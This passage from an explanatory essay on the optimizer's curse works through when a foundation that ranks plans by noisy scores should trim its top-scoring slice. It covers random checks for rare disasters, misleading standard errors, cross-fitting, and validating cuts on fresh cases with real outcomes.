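1. Fix the slice and the band before looking at any outcomes.
2. Draw past plans at random from each group and find out what they were really worth.
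3. Calculate the difference between the two sample means and its standard error, √(s_a²/n_a + s_b²/n_b), where s is the standard deviation of true values in each sample and n is the number of plans checked.
4. Test the chosen cut on fresh cases.

The random draw matters because successful plans are often easier to trace than failures. The estimated gain from trimming is (b − a) × t/q, as before.

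In the pool with 5% unreliable scores, the top 1% of plans average 0.29 and the band averages 1.48. With 50 checks in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 0.18, so the foundation would almost certainly see that trimming helps. Fifty checks are enough here because most plans in the top 1% are mediocre, which would be clear from almost any sample.

Rare disasters are much harder to detect. In the earlier example with accurate scores and harmful actions worth −20, trimming breaks even when 4.5% of the top 1% are harmful. At that rate, 50 random checks of the top 1% find no harmful actions 10% of the time, since 0.955⁵⁰ is 0.10. The sample mean is then about 2.67, compared with 1.65 for the band, and the standard error is only about 0.04. The foundation would confidently conclude that the top 1% is better, although the two groups are equally good. The standard error is misleading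 because it reflects only variation within the sample, which contains no harmful actions.

The next table assumes that the foundation already knows the mean of the band and trims the top slice if its sample mean is lower. This happens if at least three of the 50 actions it checks are harmful.

| Harmful share of the top 1% | Better policy | Chance of finding none | Chance of choosing the worse policy |
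|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Keep the top | 61% | 1% |
| 4.5% | Equally good | 10% | – |
| 7% | Trim | 3% | 31% |
| 10% | Trim | 0.5% | 11% |

If 50 checks find no harmful actions, the foundation can rule out, at the 95% level, only harmful shares above about 5.8%, which is still higher than the break-even share. Ruling out the break-even share would take 66 clean checks if harmful actions are worth −20, about 300 if they are worth −100, and about 3,000 if they are worth −1,000, so a foundation can rely less on its own record when the possible disaster is worse. A pool of 1,000 plans has only ten in its top 1%, so even 50 checks would use up the top 1% of five such pools.

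A foundation that cares only about expected value does not need 95% confidence, because wrongly keeping the top slice is no worse in principle than wrongly removing it. It needs its best estimate of the harmful share, which depends heavily on its prior beliefs when the checks find no harmful actions. If it started out thinking every share from 0 to 100% was equally likely, its estimate after 50 clean checks is 1 in 52, or 1.9%. It should then keep the top slice if harmful actions are worth −20, but remove it if they are worth −100, for which the break-even share is 1%. A foundation that started with a lower estimate could keep the top slice in both cases after the same checks.

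### Fresh cases and real outcomes

A foundation that tries many cuts and adopts the one with the best record will overestimate that cut's benefit, because it is again picking the highest of several noisy estimates. If ten cuts all made no difference and their estimated gains had independent normal errors, the best would appear to raise expected value by 1.54 standard errors on average. The real bias is smaller because cuts at neighbouring percentiles share most of their cases, but the foundation still needs cases it didn't use to choose the cut to tell whether any gain remains.

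Setting cases aside leaves fewer for choosing the cut. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, find a similar conflict in randomised experiments. The best way to pick one of several treatments is to use all the data and take the one with the highest average. That uncorrected average is also a good estimate of how well the chosen treatment works when the treatments differ a lot. When they are similar, cross-fitting gives a better estimate. It chooses a treatment on one part of the data, measures the result on another, and then swaps the parts. The foundation wants both a good cut and an accurate estimate of the gain, so it could do the same with possible cuts.

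The fresh cases must have real outcomes, because a model's predictions can repeat the errors that made the cut look good. Bastani and colleagues simulated a refugee programme in which no way of assigning people to cities could raise expected employment. Standard methods, which use a model to predict what would have happened under the new assignments, still reported gains of around 60%. Bastani and colleagues also reviewed 55 published studies of data-driven decisions and found that 53 relied on such predictions. Separate models for choosing and evaluating assignments can still share the same bias. If past assignments were random, a better method is to use only the people whom the new policy would have sent to the city they actually went to. Each outcome is then weighted by one divided by the chance of that assignment, so that rarer assignments count for more.

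Checked cases can improve a correction as well as a cut. *Targeted Parameter Estimation for Robust Empirical Bayes Ranking* (2025) cites earlier work in which the model was wrong, and predictions improved substantially when researchers set its parameters to minimise prediction error instead of using the usual closest fit to the data. The foundation could choose α for each kind of plan based on how well the resulting choices turn out. But this needs enough checked cases of each kind, while a single cut needs only two averages.

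### Checking a plan before funding it

Sometimes the foundation can check a plan's true value before committing to it. One commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends checking the best-looking options most closely, then penalising any remaining uncertainty. This can make it unnecessary to leave out the highest-scoring plans.

In the foundation's original example, the top ten plans include one disaster and nine plans worth 60, and the trimmed band averages 45. If the foundation draws one of the ten, checks it, and draws again if that plan is the disaster, it gets 60 and needs 1.1 checks on average. If a check catches the disaster only 80% of the time but never rejects a good plan, the expected value is still 52. Checking does better than trimming as long as it catches the disaster more than 62.5% of the time.
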